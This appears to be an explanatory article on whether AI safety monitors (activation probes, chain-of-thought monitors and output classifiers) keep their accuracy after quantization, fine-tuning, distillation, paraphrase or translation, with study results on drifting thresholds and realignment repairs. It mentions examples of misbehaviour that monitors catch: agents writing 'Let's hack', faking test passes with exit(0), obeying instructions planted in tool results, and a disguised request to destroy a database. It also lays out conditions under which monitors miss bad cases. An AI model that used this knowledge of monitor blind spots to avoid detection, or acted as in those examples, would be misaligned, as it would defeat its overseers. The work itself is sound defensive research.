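# Whether misbehaviour monitors survive quantization, fine-tuning, distillation, paraphrase and translation

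## Monitors, routine changes, and what it means to survive them

In AI safety, a monitor is an automatic system that scores a language model's internal activity, written reasoning or output for signs of misbehaviour or harm. Developers run monitors alongside deployed models because nobody could read everything those models write. Monitors are now the main form of oversight for AI agents working inside AI companies, according to monika_j and Hobbhahn's *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists several layers of oversight for the company's internal traffic: classifiers on a model's internal activity, then a reviewing model, then automated investigation, and finally people.

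Before relying on a monitor, a developer tests it on cases with known answers, using one version of the model and one collection of text. Later, the developer compresses the model to save money or retrains it for a customer, and users write to it in wordings and languages that the test didn't cover. None of these people is trying to evade the monitor, but it may no longer be as accurate as it was when tested.

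### Three kinds of monitor

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, called activations, at every layer of its network. A probe is a small classifier that reads these activations. *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) describes the baseline method, which fits a logistic regression to the activations of one layer on a labelled dataset. The fit produces a vector w, with one weight for each activation, and an offset b. For a text with activations a, the probe's score is σ(w·a + b), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The verdict is "flag" if the score exceeds a threshold τ, and "pass" otherwise. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses this rule, with several more elaborate scoring functions, to catch requests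 for help with cyberattacks. Probes cost little to run because the model has already computed its activations, and the paper's best probes roughly matched classifiers built on full Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that scores every token passing through a model called Beam. The probe is a small recurrent network of about 350,000 parameters. In one synthetic session, a user presents a destructive job as routine "billing offboarding". The user first asks the agent to check which machines it can reach, and the score stays below the alert threshold. Later the user asks the agent to overwrite a database ledger with random bytes so that nobody can recover it. The score crosses the threshold partway through that message and triggers an alert.

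A chain-of-thought monitor is a language model that reads another model's written reasoning and judges whether it shows misbehaviour. This can work because models often state their intentions in their reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) cites reasoning that contains phrases such as "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage". *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such monitors, gives each monitor the user's task and the model's solution or reasoning, and asks for a yes-or-no verdict.

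A coding agent told to make failing tests pass might plan in its reasoning to call exit(0), which ends the program with a success code before any test can fail. A monitor might return a confidence of 90 out of 100 that this is misbehaviour, and with a threshold of 50, the plan would be flagged. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of monitors that look for errors in reasoning, uses stated confidence as a score in this way. If the monitor returns only yes or no, the threshold is implicit in the monitoring model, and an operator can change it only by rewriting the prompt.

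An output classifier labels prompts or replies safe or unsafe from their text alone. Llama Guard is a well-known example. People also call these classifiers guard models, or safety judges when they score evaluations. Alfano and colleagues compared their probe with several output classifiers, including the general-purpose model Kimi K3, which they prompted with their cyber policy. Kimi K3 read each passage along with the text before it and rated its harmfulness as a whole number from 0 to 100. On the request to destroy the ledger, its score stayed below its threshold, so it raised no alert. One of the passages it scored in that session included the agent's reasoning, so the line between an output classifier and a chain-of-thought monitor is not sharp. It depends on which text the operator gives the model and what the operator asks about it.

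### Five routine changes

Quantization stores each of a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, in fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16. The model then needs less memory and costs less to run. Rounding changes every weight slightly, and developers choose rounding schemes that change the model's answers as little as possible.

Fine-tuning continues training a finished model on a smaller, more specific set of examples, such as a company's support conversations. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a popular form that uses less compute. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra matrices, called an adapter, whose output is added as a correction to the output of the original weights. An operator can load the adapter when a customer needs it or merge it permanently into the weights. QLoRA trains the adapter on top of an already quantized model.

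Distillation trains a student model, usually a smaller one, to reproduce the outputs of a teacher model. The aim is to keep much of the teacher's ability at a much lower running cost.

A paraphrase puts the same content into different words, which happens constantly in ordinary use. Two users may phrase the same request differently, a model may word its answers differently when asked the same question twice, and software may shorten or reformat a text before passing it on.

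Translation restates the content in another language. People write to models in their own languages, and models reply (and sometimes reason) in those languages too. An operator with an English-language monitor may also machine-translate everything first, so the monitor receives only the translation.

### Which change reaches which monitor

Quantization, fine-tuning and distillation are model-side changes, which alter the monitored model's weights or numerical precision. Paraphrase and translation alter only the words, so they are text-side changes.

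| Monitor | Model-side change | Text-side change |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Direct: different weights produce different activations | Indirect: different words produce different activations |
| Chain-of-thought monitor | Only if the model's written reasoning changes | Direct |
| Output classifier | Only if the model's replies change; no effect on users' prompts | Direct |

A probe is the most exposed, because it depends on the activations of one particular model. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, draws the contrast with text-level guardrails, which are easier to reuse across models but cannot read a model's internal state. An output classifier that screens only users' prompts would give the same verdicts if its operator replaced the model behind it overnight. (The classifier is itself a model, of course, and someone may quantize or retrain that one. The change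 then falls on the monitor directly.)

A change to the model affects a text monitor only by changing what the model writes, but it can change the writing considerably. Korbak and colleagues warn that a training penalty on long reasoning might lead a model to skip important steps, and a monitor cannot read steps that the model leaves out. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures this kind of effect by planting a cue that points to a particular answer, then testing whether a monitor can tell from the reasoning alone if the cue influenced the model.

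Nobody can see directly which answers the cue caused, so the method works from totals. If a model gives the cued answer 60% of the time with the cue and 20% without it, the cue accounts for at least 40 of those 60 points, and a useful monitor should flag at least two thirds of the cued answers. Retraining the model can change this figure even if the monitor stays the same, so the test measures a property of the model and the monitor together.

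### Invariance in symbols

Take the probe first. Write φ(x) for the original model's activations on an input x, at the layer the probe reads, and h for the probe trained on them. An update turns the model into a new one with activations φ′(x). A frozen probe is the same h, unchanged, applied to φ′(x). Strict invariance would require

h(φ′(x)) = h(φ(x)) for every input x.

Duan requires only that h be about as accurate on φ′ as it was on φ, which is a weaker and more useful condition. The formula assumes that the two models have matching layers of the same width. Quantization and LoRA preserve this match. A distilled student may have fewer layers, or activations of a different length, and then h(φ′(x)) is undefined until someone chooses a layer and builds a conversion.

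For a text monitor g and a rewrite t that preserves meaning, the condition is

g(t(x)) = g(x),

where g gives the verdict, since a score may wobble harmlessly as long as it stays on the same side of the threshold. A probe facing reworded text has to meet the same condition with its activations in between: h(φ(t(x))) = h(φ(x)).

Neither equation depends on whether the verdict is right. A monitor that flags nothing satisfies both, while one that misses a harmful request in its original wording but catches it in paraphrase violates the second, even though its verdict improved. Invariance is therefore worth measuring only alongside accuracy. Some language-model monitors also occasionally change their verdict on identical input, so a tester needs to know how often this happens before attributing a changed verdict to a rewrite.

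### Ranking, thresholds and calibration

Accuracy itself comes apart into two abilities, and a routine change can damage either one and leave the other alone.

One of them is ranking: giving bad cases higher scores than good ones. The usual measure is AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen bad case scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. With S⁺ for a bad case's score and S⁻ for a good one's, Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes it as

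AUC = P(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ P(S⁺ = S⁻),

so that ties count half. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. No threshold appears in the formula.

A monitor in use needs a threshold, though, which determines both its false-positive rate (the share of good cases it flags) and its recall (the share of bad cases it catches). Yang and colleagues report the miss rate, which is one minus recall. Since anyone can raise recall by flagging more cases, the informative figure is recall at a fixed false-positive rate, such as the share of bad cases the monitor catches when it flags 5% of good ones.

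A monitor is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities, so that about 80% of the cases it scores at about 0.8 are bad. Many papers also use "calibrating" to mean choosing a threshold on a set of known cases. That is a different operation, and "setting the threshold" is a clearer name for it.

An update can preserve a monitor's ranking of cases and still make its old threshold miss more of the bad ones. Suppose the scores of good cases are normally distributed with mean 0 and those of bad cases with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.645 flags 5% of the good cases and about 64% of the bad ones, and the AUC is 0.92. If an update then lowers every score by 1, the ranking doesn't change, so the AUC is still 0.92. But the old threshold is now 0.645 above the bad cases' mean instead of 0.355 below it, so recall falls to about 26%.

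The last row of the table is a different accident. There the update lowers only the bad cases' scores.

| | AUC | Good cases flagged | Bad cases caught | Bad cases caught after resetting to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 0.92 | 5% | 64% | 64% |
| Every score falls by 1 | 0.92 | 0.4% | 26% | 64% |
| Only bad cases' scores fall by 1 | 0.76 | 5% | 26% | 26% |

Both failures reduce recall by the same amount, but they need different remedies. When every score falls by 1, the operator can restore the lost recall by lowering the threshold by 1, and needs only good cases from the updated model to find the new value. (Gao calculates that certifying a 5% threshold with 95% confidence takes at least 59 independent good cases.) When the bad cases' scores fall towards those of the good cases, changing the threshold doesn't help, and the monitor needs repair or retraining.

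A uniform fall in scores makes false alarms nearly vanish, which an operator watching the alarm count could easily mistake for an improvement. If only the bad cases' scores fall, the false-alarm rate does not change, and detecting the problem requires labelled bad cases. A uniform shift also spoils calibration. If the score is the input to σ, a fall of 1 lowers the stated probability from 0.80 to 0.60 for a case that is just as likely to be bad as before.

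Real scores do not follow bell curves, and the gap between AUC and recall can be much wider than in the example. Gao tested monitors that predicted whether an agent would carry out a planted instruction it had just read in a tool result. One probe reached an AUC of 0.92, as in the example, but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. Gao had required 40 bad cases beforehand and so treats the test as too small to settle much, but the result is still far below the example's 64% recall. In the same experiment, thresholds meant to give 10% false alarms gave 18.7% for the main activation monitor and 20.0% for a version that also used the visible text.

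One difficulty in such tests is deciding what counts as one case. Each of Gao's cases contained ten attempts by the agent. If each harmless attempt has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a case of ten harmless attempts has about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

A monitor's false-positive rate can change at a fixed threshold even when the model has not been updated. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds to flag at most 5% of benign sessions in a validation set and kept them fixed. The probe then flagged 5.44% of benign sessions in the main test set, 0.56% of a separate collection of 3,217 benign coding sessions, and 5.73% of 750 isolated benign questions about cybersecurity. Sessions and single questions are different units, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they all come from the same probe on the same model, with only the text changed.

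Model updates can cause the same gap between the two measures. Across all of Duan's updates, probes for harmful prompts lost a median of only 0.024 in AUC but a median of 10 percentage points in recall at a 1% false-positive rate. Duan does not state whether the thresholds stayed fixed or were reset for each updated model. If they were reset, the ten-point loss reflects worse ranking among the highest-scoring cases, but if they stayed fixed, some of it may come from a shift in scores that a new threshold would correct.

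### What makes a change benign

A transformation is benign if someone makes it for ordinary reasons, not to evade the monitor, and if the correct verdict is the same before and after. Intent is usually easy to establish. It is harder to establish that the correct verdict stays the same, and this condition fails in different ways on the two sides.

Changing a model's weights may also change its behaviour, which makes some monitors harder to test. Duan's probes mostly avoid this problem because they mostly classify the user's prompt, and a harmful prompt stays harmful however the model is changed. When a monitor classifies replies, the correct label may change with the reply. For example, fine-tuning may lead a model to refuse a request it used to fulfil, and an output classifier that flagged the old reply would be correct to pass the new one. To test this kind of monitor after an update, someone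 has to label the new replies or run the monitor on identical stored text.

Testing a monitor on paraphrased or translated text requires rewrites that keep the original meaning, and asking for the same meaning does not guarantee it. A paraphrasing model can drop a "not". It can also turn "Let's hack the test" into "Let's find another way to pass the test", which reads as a fair paraphrase but removes the evidence of misbehaviour. Translation may blur whether a speaker is asking how an attack works or asking for help with one. Detecting cyber misuse depends almost entirely on that distinction, since harmful requests closely resemble ordinary defensive ones, as Kramár and colleagues point out. In each of these cases a changed verdict may be correct, and a tester who does not check whether the meaning was preserved will attribute the rewriter's error to the monitor.

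Whether a rewritten text counts as the same also depends on what the monitor is for. One of Duan's probes detects concrete personal details. If a rewrite replaces a phone number with the words "her phone number", a reader would say that the message has hardly changed, but the detail the probe is meant to detect is gone. The check therefore has to establish whether the correct label still applies after the rewrite, and general similarity of meaning is only a rough guide to that.

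In one difficult category of Yang and colleagues' benchmark, a model exploits loopholes in its task. They count a response in this category as misbehaviour only if two experts independently agree. A tester could apply the same rule to rewrites and discard any pair on which the experts differ. But the rewrites that changed least pass most easily, and a monitor tested only on near-copies of its original cases will look steadier than it is.

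## Frozen probes when the model is quantized or fine-tuned

Duan trained probes on two small open models, froze the probes, and scored them again after twelve routine updates to the models to see how often a probe still worked on the updated model. Quantization rarely did much harm. Fine-tuning cut the AUC of nearly half the probes by 0.05 or more and left about one in seven with an AUC below 0.70.

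Later experiments support the contrast, but their estimates of the damage differ. They also show that a probe can rank prompts almost as well as before, leaving its AUC nearly unchanged, while its old threshold flags fifteen times as many harmless prompts.

### What Duan measured

Duan trained probes for four tasks on each of two open chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it (about 2 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (about 7 billion). The harmfulness probes separate harmful from harmless prompts in WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset. The privacy probes detect concrete personal details in texts that are otherwise alike. The refusal-compliance probes use the 450 prompts in XSTest to separate unsafe requests from safe ones that only sound unsafe, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The high-stakes probes separate serious from trivial settings in synthetic prompts, which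 are built from matching templates that keep the topic the same.

Each probe is a logistic regression on the activations at the last token of the prompt. Duan trained five probes at each of six layers (4, 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24), each on a different random 85% of the training examples. Each dataset had up to 1,000 examples, with 30% reserved for testing.

Five of the twelve updates quantized the model. INT8 and NF4 store the weights in 8 and 4 bits, respectively. GPTQ and AWQ also round only the weights, but use sample data to decide how. W8A8 rounds both the weights and the activations to 8 bits. The other seven updates were fine-tunes. Duan trained three LoRA adapters, one on general instructions, one on safe behaviour and refusals, and one on rewriting text to remove personal information. Each counted as two updates, first as a separate adapter and then merged into the weights. The last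 fine-tune was a QLoRA safety adapter on an NF4 model. The safety and privacy training data did not overlap with the matching probes' datasets.

The unit of counting is a cell: one probe, at one layer of one model, after one update. Gemma had no public GPTQ, AWQ or W8A8 version, which leaves 21 pairs of model and update. With four tasks, six layers and five probes for each pair, that makes 2,520 cells. In each of them Duan computed

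ΔAUC = AUC(h on φ′) − AUC(h on φ),

the frozen probe's AUC on the updated model minus its AUC on the original, using the same test prompts. Before the full run Duan fixed two criteria. A big drop is a loss of at least 0.05, and an operational failure is an AUC below 0.70 after the update. A frozen probe that has lost accuracy because of an update is stale.

### Which updates and which probes

| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
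|---|---|---|---|---|
| INT8 and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.75% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.75% | 13.75% |

Quantization produced 16 big drops in 840 cells, using a cutoff of 0.05, and no operational failures. At any cutoff from 0.03 to 0.07, fewer than 7% of quantization cells had a big drop, compared with more than 35% for every kind of fine-tuning.

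Duan explains this by the different aims of quantization and fine-tuning. Engineers design quantization to preserve a model's outputs, and apparently this also leaves the activations nearly unchanged. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the outputs, and nothing in the training keeps the activations in place for a probe.

Merged and separate adapters gave almost identical results, as expected, since both apply the same correction. The two sets of big drops overlapped by 98%. This confirms that the change in the weights causes the drops, however an operator serves the adapter. The merged cells therefore add very little evidence to the LoRA cells.

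The four tasks differed almost as much as the updates did.

| Probe | Median AUC before | Median change in AUC | Change in recall at 1% false positives | Change in recall at 5% false positives | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.848 | −0.089 | −6.7 points | −13.8 points | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | 0.946 | −0.024 | −10.0 points | −8.7 points | 35.9% | 4.3% |
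| High-stakes | 0.983 | −0.014 | −11.7 points | −6.9 points | 21.0% | 4.0% |
| Refusal-compliance | 0.993 | −0.005 | −3.3 points | −1.7 points | 7.9% | 0% |

These rates understate the effect of fine-tuning because a third of the cells in each are quantization cells. Privacy probes had 360 big drops, at most 16 of them from quantization, so at least 344 of the 420 privacy cells with a fine-tuned model (82%) had a big drop. For refusal-compliance probes, the same calculation gives at most 12%.

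Privacy probes also started closer to the threshold for operational failure. A typical one reaches it after losing 0.15 in AUC, compared with 0.29 for a typical refusal-compliance probe.

Privacy probes could also be expected to do worse because two of the seven fine-tunes (the privacy adapter, separate and merged) trained the model to handle personal information differently, which changed what the probe reads. I doubt this explains most of the result, though, because in a later experiment privacy probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 in AUC under each of three updates, including safety training. Duan suggests that a concrete detail such as a phone number is a narrow feature, which fine-tuning can displace more easily than a broad one like harmfulness, but nobody has tested this.

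The subject of a fine-tune doesn't reliably predict which probes it will damage. Harmfulness probes degraded mainly under safety training and lost just 0.017 under the privacy adapter, as the subjects would suggest. But refusal-compliance probes mostly survived safety training, even though it was about refusals.

### How far to trust the percentages

Duan gives a 95% confidence interval of 39.8% to 47.0% for LoRA's big-drop rate of 43.3%. The formula treats the 720 cells as independent, but they aren't, because they come from only 24 combinations of model, task and adapter. Within each combination, thirty probes are tested on the same updated model and the same prompts, and the five probes at each layer were trained on largely the same examples.

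If those five always agreed, there would be 144 independent results, and the same formula would give an interval of 36% to 51%. If the six layers also agreed, there would be 24 results and an interval of 26% to 63%. The correct width is somewhere between that of the published interval and that of this widest one. The gap between fine-tuning and quantization is large enough to hold under any of these intervals, but smaller differences, such as 43% against 54%, are much less certain.

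Duan trained the safety adapter with three random seeds, and the median change in AUC varied by up to 0.024 between them. The repeated runs rule out one unusual run as the cause of the result, but the variation between seeds is about two thirds as large as LoRA's median drop in AUC.

The percentages give every layer equal weight, but a developer would deploy a probe at one layer, presumably the best one. Most losses were moderate, but some were very large, and the large ones clustered at particular combinations of layer and task. So 43% is closer to the risk for a randomly chosen layer than to the risk for the probe a careful developer would choose.

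### Attempts to repeat the result

In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) repeated the refusal-compliance part of the benchmark on Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. (They describe both as Duan's models, but only the 7B is.) They trained probes on XSTest at the same six layers, then either quantized the model or fine-tuned it on 256 or 512 examples, half of which taught it to refuse unsafe requests. The table gives the mean change in AUC across the layers.

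| Update | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| INT8 | −0.023 | −0.003 |
| NF4 | −0.036 | −0.002 |
| LoRA, 256 examples | −0.097 | −0.081 |
| LoRA, 512 examples | −0.080 | −0.051 |
| QLoRA, 256 examples | −0.093 | −0.048 |
| QLoRA, 512 examples | −0.098 | −0.058 |

Fine-tuning again harmed the probes far more than quantization did, and most of the quantization loss on the smaller model came from a single layer. But Duan found refusal-compliance probes the most stable, with a median loss of 0.005, and here they lost ten to twenty times as much. One badly damaged layer lowers a mean far more than a median, which may explain some of the difference. The fine-tuning recipes also differed. At the least, Duan's low figure for these probes can't be relied on.

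The same table helps explain why QLoRA, which Duan calls the most damaging update in the benchmark, harms probes even though NF4 quantization alone is nearly harmless. In both studies, QLoRA did more harm than NF4 alone. On Qwen2.5-7B, NF4 lowered the probe's score by 0.002, and QLoRA lowered it by around 0.05. Rounding leaves the activations roughly where they were, but training an adapter on the rounded model then moves them, just as it would on an unrounded model.

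Bakker and Louizos's results suggest that quantizing the model before fine-tuning, as QLoRA does, harms a probe no more than ordinary LoRA. They gave both methods the same training, and the average losses were 0.074 for QLoRA and 0.077 for LoRA. Duan found a higher rate for QLoRA, but that may come from the safety training, because Duan's only QLoRA adapter was for safety, while the LoRA figures average over general, safety and privacy adapters.

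*Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) reports much smaller losses. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with nine LoRA adapters and found a median AUC loss of about 0.009 at the layer they had chosen in advance. When averaged over five probes, none of the nine results met either of Duan's criteria. Shire and Kim say they cannot explain the difference.

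Their probes differ from Duan's in several ways that could matter. They chose the layer with the best AUC on held-out prompts, averaged the activations over all the prompt's tokens instead of reading only the last, and trained on 3,200 prompts, compared with at most about 600 for Duan. They also regularized strongly, which keeps a probe's weights small. Bakker and Louizos regularized much less, and Duan does not report a regularization strength.

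Layer and regularization both seem to affect how well a frozen probe transfers. When Shire and Kim transferred probes between publicly released models, AUC at the chosen layer never changed by more than 0.006. At the worst layer it fell by 0.106, or by 0.157 with weak regularization. But in eight of the ten cases they examined this way, even the worst layer lost less than 0.05, so a bad choice of layer cannot fully explain Duan's figures.

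There is little evidence from larger models. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) applied frozen probes to fine-tuned versions of models including Qwen3-14B, but these probes measure whether a model treats a statement as real, so the results provide little information about detecting misbehaviour.

### When the ranking survives and the threshold does not

The recall figures in the table of tasks are imprecise because the test sets are small. A dataset of 1,000 examples leaves about 150 good cases for testing, so a 1% false-positive rate depends on one or two of them. XSTest leaves about 75 safe prompts, so 1% is less than one prompt, and the reported loss of 3.3 points is two unsafe prompts out of 60.

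Duan may also have reset the thresholds after each update, as "recall at 1%" normally implies. Duan gives no false-positive rate for an old threshold on an updated model, so the table may omit failures that occur when the threshold isn't reset.

Shire and Kim trained harmfulness probes on released models of up to 9 billion parameters and set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of benign prompts. They then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the model's successor, running 18 tests on 16 updates. Nine tests started from base models, which have learned only to predict text, and in most of these the successor was the base model's chat version. In most of the other nine, the successor was the next chat model or the next stage of a chat model's training.

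The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine tests that started from base models. In the other nine tests, it at least doubled in two and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differ in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so Shire and Kim do not attribute the difference to the kind of update. They mention an anonymous concurrent paper in which updates to a chat model moved thresholds less than updates to a base model.

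The share of benign prompts that the probe flagged rose most when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, from 1.01% to 15.12%. Its AUC fell only from 0.917 to 0.911. The probe also caught 79% of harmful prompts, up from 40%, because nearly all scores had risen.

By contrast, between versions 0.1 and 0.2 of the Mistral chat model, false alarms fell by about 95% and recall fell from 74% to 37%. AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. Under Duan's criteria, which use only AUC, none of the 18 probes counts as stale.

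To find out how the scores had changed, Shire and Kim shifted and stretched the benign prompts' old scores to match the mean and spread of the new ones, then counted how many exceeded the old threshold. This estimate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 57 of 63 cases, or 46 with shifting alone. In most cases, then, the scores had moved more or less together. The method was less reliable where accuracy mattered most, succeeding in 17 of the 22 cases in which the share of benign prompts above the threshold had changed substantially.

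Safety training had the strongest effect in Shire and Kim's LoRA experiments. On a logarithmic scale, an adapter trained on the safety dataset PKU-SafeRLHF moved the false-positive rate more than five times as far from its target as one trained on general instructions for the same number of steps. At the worst layer, 25 steps of safety training raised the rate to 21 times its target, compared with 1.6 times for general training. More steps did not increase the deviation. Shire and Kim's interpretation is that safety training moves benign prompts towards the side of the activation space that the probe scores as more harmful, but they ran each adapter only once.

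Shire and Kim corrected the thresholds by running 1,000 stored benign prompts through each updated model in the first group and resetting the threshold at the top 1% of scores. This brought the average false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target, but resetting the threshold does not necessarily restore recall. On the Mistral chat model, recall was 40% before the update and 35% after the correction.

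### Drift or erasure

When a frozen probe does lose AUC, the cause may be either erasure or drift. In erasure, the updated model no longer represents the distinction the probe was trained to detect. In drift, the model still represents the distinction as well as before, but in a different direction in its activation space, so the probe's old weights no longer detect it.

A frozen probe's AUC can fall because an update rotates the activations or because it moves the good and bad cases closer together, and training a new probe helps distinguish the two. Suppose activations have two dimensions, with good cases centred at (0, 0), bad cases centred at (2, 0), and random noise of standard deviation 1 in each dimension. A probe that uses the first coordinate has an AUC of 0.92. If an update rotates everything by 60 degrees, the bad cases move to (1, 1.73), the gap along the first coordinate shrinks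 from 2 to 1, and the old probe's AUC falls to 0.76. A new probe aligned with the new direction would restore the AUC to 0.92. If the update instead moved the bad cases to (1, 0), the old probe's AUC would also fall to 0.76, but no new probe could do better.

Retraining therefore distinguishes between the two explanations. Duan trained new probes on the updated models' activations in 42 cells, and they recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Shire and Kim also retrained their probes after each update. The new AUC was typically within 0.01 of the frozen probe's, with no sign that the updates had made harmful prompts harder to separate.

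This is good evidence of drift for short fine-tunes and for the usual steps that turn a base model into a chat model, but it may not extend to every kind of training. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) followed models through later stages of training, including reinforcement learning on code, with a probe that reads which item in a list the model has paired with which name. A frozen probe's accuracy changed differently from that of a probe refitted at each stage, so the frozen probe's accuracy alone could not show how much of the information remained. This was not a safety probe, but the same comparison would be worth making for a monitor after long training.

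Drift can be much larger than in Duan's benchmark. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes on a model still in training fell nearly to chance within 1,500 steps.

### Realigning the activations

If the information has only moved, it should be possible to move it back and keep the old probe. Duan's method for this begins with a set of prompts that need no labels. Running each prompt x through both the original and the updated model gives a pair of activations, φ(x) and φ′(x), at the layer the probe reads. The next step is to fit a matrix A that turns the new activations into the old ones as nearly as possible. Duan does not say how, but the standard way is to choose the A that minimizes

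Σ ‖Aφ′(x) − φ(x)‖²

over all the prompts. From then on, the operator multiplies every new activation by A before giving it to the probe, so the score is h(Aφ′(x)). In the two-dimensional example, A would be a rotation by 60 degrees in the other direction. One matrix per layer serves every probe on that layer, because nothing in the fit depends on what the probes detect.

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells. In 105, the probe was not stale enough to need a repair, and realignment repaired all of the other 111. A repair had to recover at least half of the lost AUC or bring a failed probe back above 0.70. The recoveries were much more than half. Privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861 at their best, compared with 0.855 before the update. Harmfulness probes returned to between 0.954 and 0.958, compared with 0.951.

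Duan ran two controls to check that the fit itself was responsible. One replaced A with a random rotation. The other fitted A on shuffled pairs, which matched the new activations for one prompt with the old activations for another. Both made the probes much worse, so realignment depends on knowing which new activation corresponds to which old one. The prompts used to fit A were separate from the test prompts.

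Duan had prepared more demanding repairs in case realignment failed, namely recalibrating the scores, training a new probe on a few labels, and full retraining, but none was needed. Recalibration was almost certain to prove unnecessary because Duan judged repairs by AUC, which depends only on the order of a probe's scores, and rescaling the scores cannot change that order. The result doesn't show whether a realigned probe would still need a new threshold.

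Realigning a probe often leaves its false-positive rate off target. When Shire and Kim realigned their probes using a least-squares fit with a penalty on large coefficients, the rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 tests. With a fit that allowed only rotations and reflections, it was off by that much in 13 of 27. Their frozen probes had kept their AUC before realignment, so these results don't show how well realignment works on a badly degraded probe. Still, an operator who realigns a probe and keeps the old threshold can't assume that the old false-positive rate has been restored.

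Restricting A to a rotation limits recovery when drift is severe. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, rotation alone recovered about half of the drift, and full recovery also required stretching or mixing some of the directions. Realignment does not always succeed, either. Shire and Kim describe another anonymous paper, which studied the later training stages of two models with 4 and 7 billion parameters. Realignment closed much of the gap in that study, but it sometimes fell short of a retrained probe or did worse than leaving the probe unchanged. Some frozen probes still work without realignment after representations rotate. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, reports this for harmfulness probes applied to distilled models.

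Retraining the probe is simpler than realigning it if the developer kept the original training prompts and their labels. The labels do not depend on the model, so the only extra work is running the prompts through the new model. Realignment is most useful when the labelled data are no longer available, for instance because an outside supplier built the probe or the examples were private. It also needs the original model or its stored activations, so a developer has to plan for it before switching the old version off.

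Bakker and Louizos tried to avoid the repair by building a different probe. They join each prompt's activations from six layers into one vector, measure its angles to the vectors of 315 fixed reference prompts, and train the probe on those angles. Fine-tuning the model lowered this probe's AUC by at most 0.012 on Qwen2.5-7B and by 0.033 to 0.042 on Qwen2.5-3B, much less than it lowered the ordinary probes' AUC.

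Part of the gain may come from combining six layers, which makes damage to any one of them matter less. Bakker and Louizos did not test an ordinary probe on the same six layers together. When they used the angles at one layer at a time, the results on the 7B model were worse than an ordinary probe's, with a loss of 0.130 in one case.

### Predicting which probes will fail

A company with many probes on many versions of a model may not want to re-test all of them after each update. Duan tried to predict how much performance each probe would lose after a given update, using facts known before re-testing, such as the task, the type of update, the layer, the probe's original AUC, and how far apart good and bad cases were in the original activations.

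The baseline was a lookup table that predicts a cell's loss from the average loss of similar cells. To make the test hard, Duan withheld a whole category from the training data and tested predictions on it. The scores are Spearman correlations, which measure how well the predicted order of losses matches the real order, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

| Withheld from training | Best lookup table | Best learned predictor | Gain |
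|---|---|---|---|
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | 0.136 |
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | 0.092 |
| One task | 0.617 | 0.669 | 0.053 |
| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | 0.026 |

Duan decided in advance that a gain of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests would count as success, and the predictor achieved this in three. The gain for an unseen task is marginal. It is also less convincing because Duan compared the best of sixteen combinations of method and features with the best of eight lookup tables, which gave the learned predictor more chances to score well by luck.

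The predictor did not pass the test closest to a developer's situation with a new model, in which it was trained on results from one of the study's two models, Gemma or Qwen, and had to predict results for the other. It ranked the cells fairly well, but so did the lookup table, which suggests that the broad pattern of losses carried over between the models and that the additional features contributed little. Two models are too few to tell whether a third would fit the pattern.

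The rankings could still save work. If a developer had time to re-test only 30% of the cells, choosing those cells with the learned predictor would catch as many as 38 percentage points more of the big drops than the alternatives Duan tried. Duan recommends using the predictor to decide which cells to re-test first, not to replace re-testing.

Duan's list of risks also predicts only losses in AUC. Across 156 combinations of model update, dataset and layer, Shire and Kim found a correlation of 0.37 between the loss in AUC and the change in the false-positive rate, with an interval from −0.17 to 0.67. A probe near the bottom of the list could therefore still have a badly misplaced threshold. Running stored benign prompts through the new model once is enough to check, and this takes little enough compute to do for every probe after every update.

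## What rounding the weights does to a monitor

Quantization changes almost every weight in a model, but it seriously harmed only a handful of the frozen probes in Duan's 840 tests. The arithmetic of rounding mostly explains why, and it also shows which of a probe's classifications could still change.

### From one weight to a probe's score

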